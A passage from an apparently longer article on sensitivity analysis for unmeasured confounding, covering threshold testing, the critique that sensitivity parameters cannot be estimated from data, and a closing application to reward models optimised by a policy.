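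Young and Dillon partly defend the analysis, because the feature did have a strong negative effect and the method correctly showed that confounding was unlikely to explain it away. When the size of an effect matters, they recommend testing against a threshold other than zero, such as the cost of the treatment. If the feature were worth releasing only for a fall of at least 50 points, the estimate of 54 would have led to the wrong decision, and a bias of just over 4 points could have accounted for the error. They also treat a poor fit between the recorded variables and the outcome as a warning.

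### Assuming a bias or assuming none

A fair objection to sensitivity analysis is that it replaces an unknown bias with an unknown parameter, which can't be estimated from the same data. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* notes that data alone cannot refute the assumption of no omitted-variable bias, so they can't show that the bias is 5% or 20% either.

Defenders reply that researchers who run an ordinary regression also assume a value for the parameter, namely zero. Varying it at least lets readers see how much the conclusion depends on that value. Cinelli and Hazlett claim only that the method shows what kind of confounder would change the conclusion. Researchers then need knowledge of the subject to rule that kind out. Such checks were still uncommon when they wrote. Of 64 papers in leading political science journals in 2017 that made causal claims without a randomised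 experiment, only four included a formal sensitivity analysis.

This reply is convincing for a claim such as "raters prefer answers that cite sources", where people can name the likely confounders and argue about their strength. It is weaker for a reward that a policy will optimise. Developers know about ordinary outputs, but training may produce outputs unlike any they considered when they chose the parameter. They can respond by limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point. In the table of guaranteed changes, a developer who is confident only that r is at least 0.7 can safely choose among four programs but not among 100.
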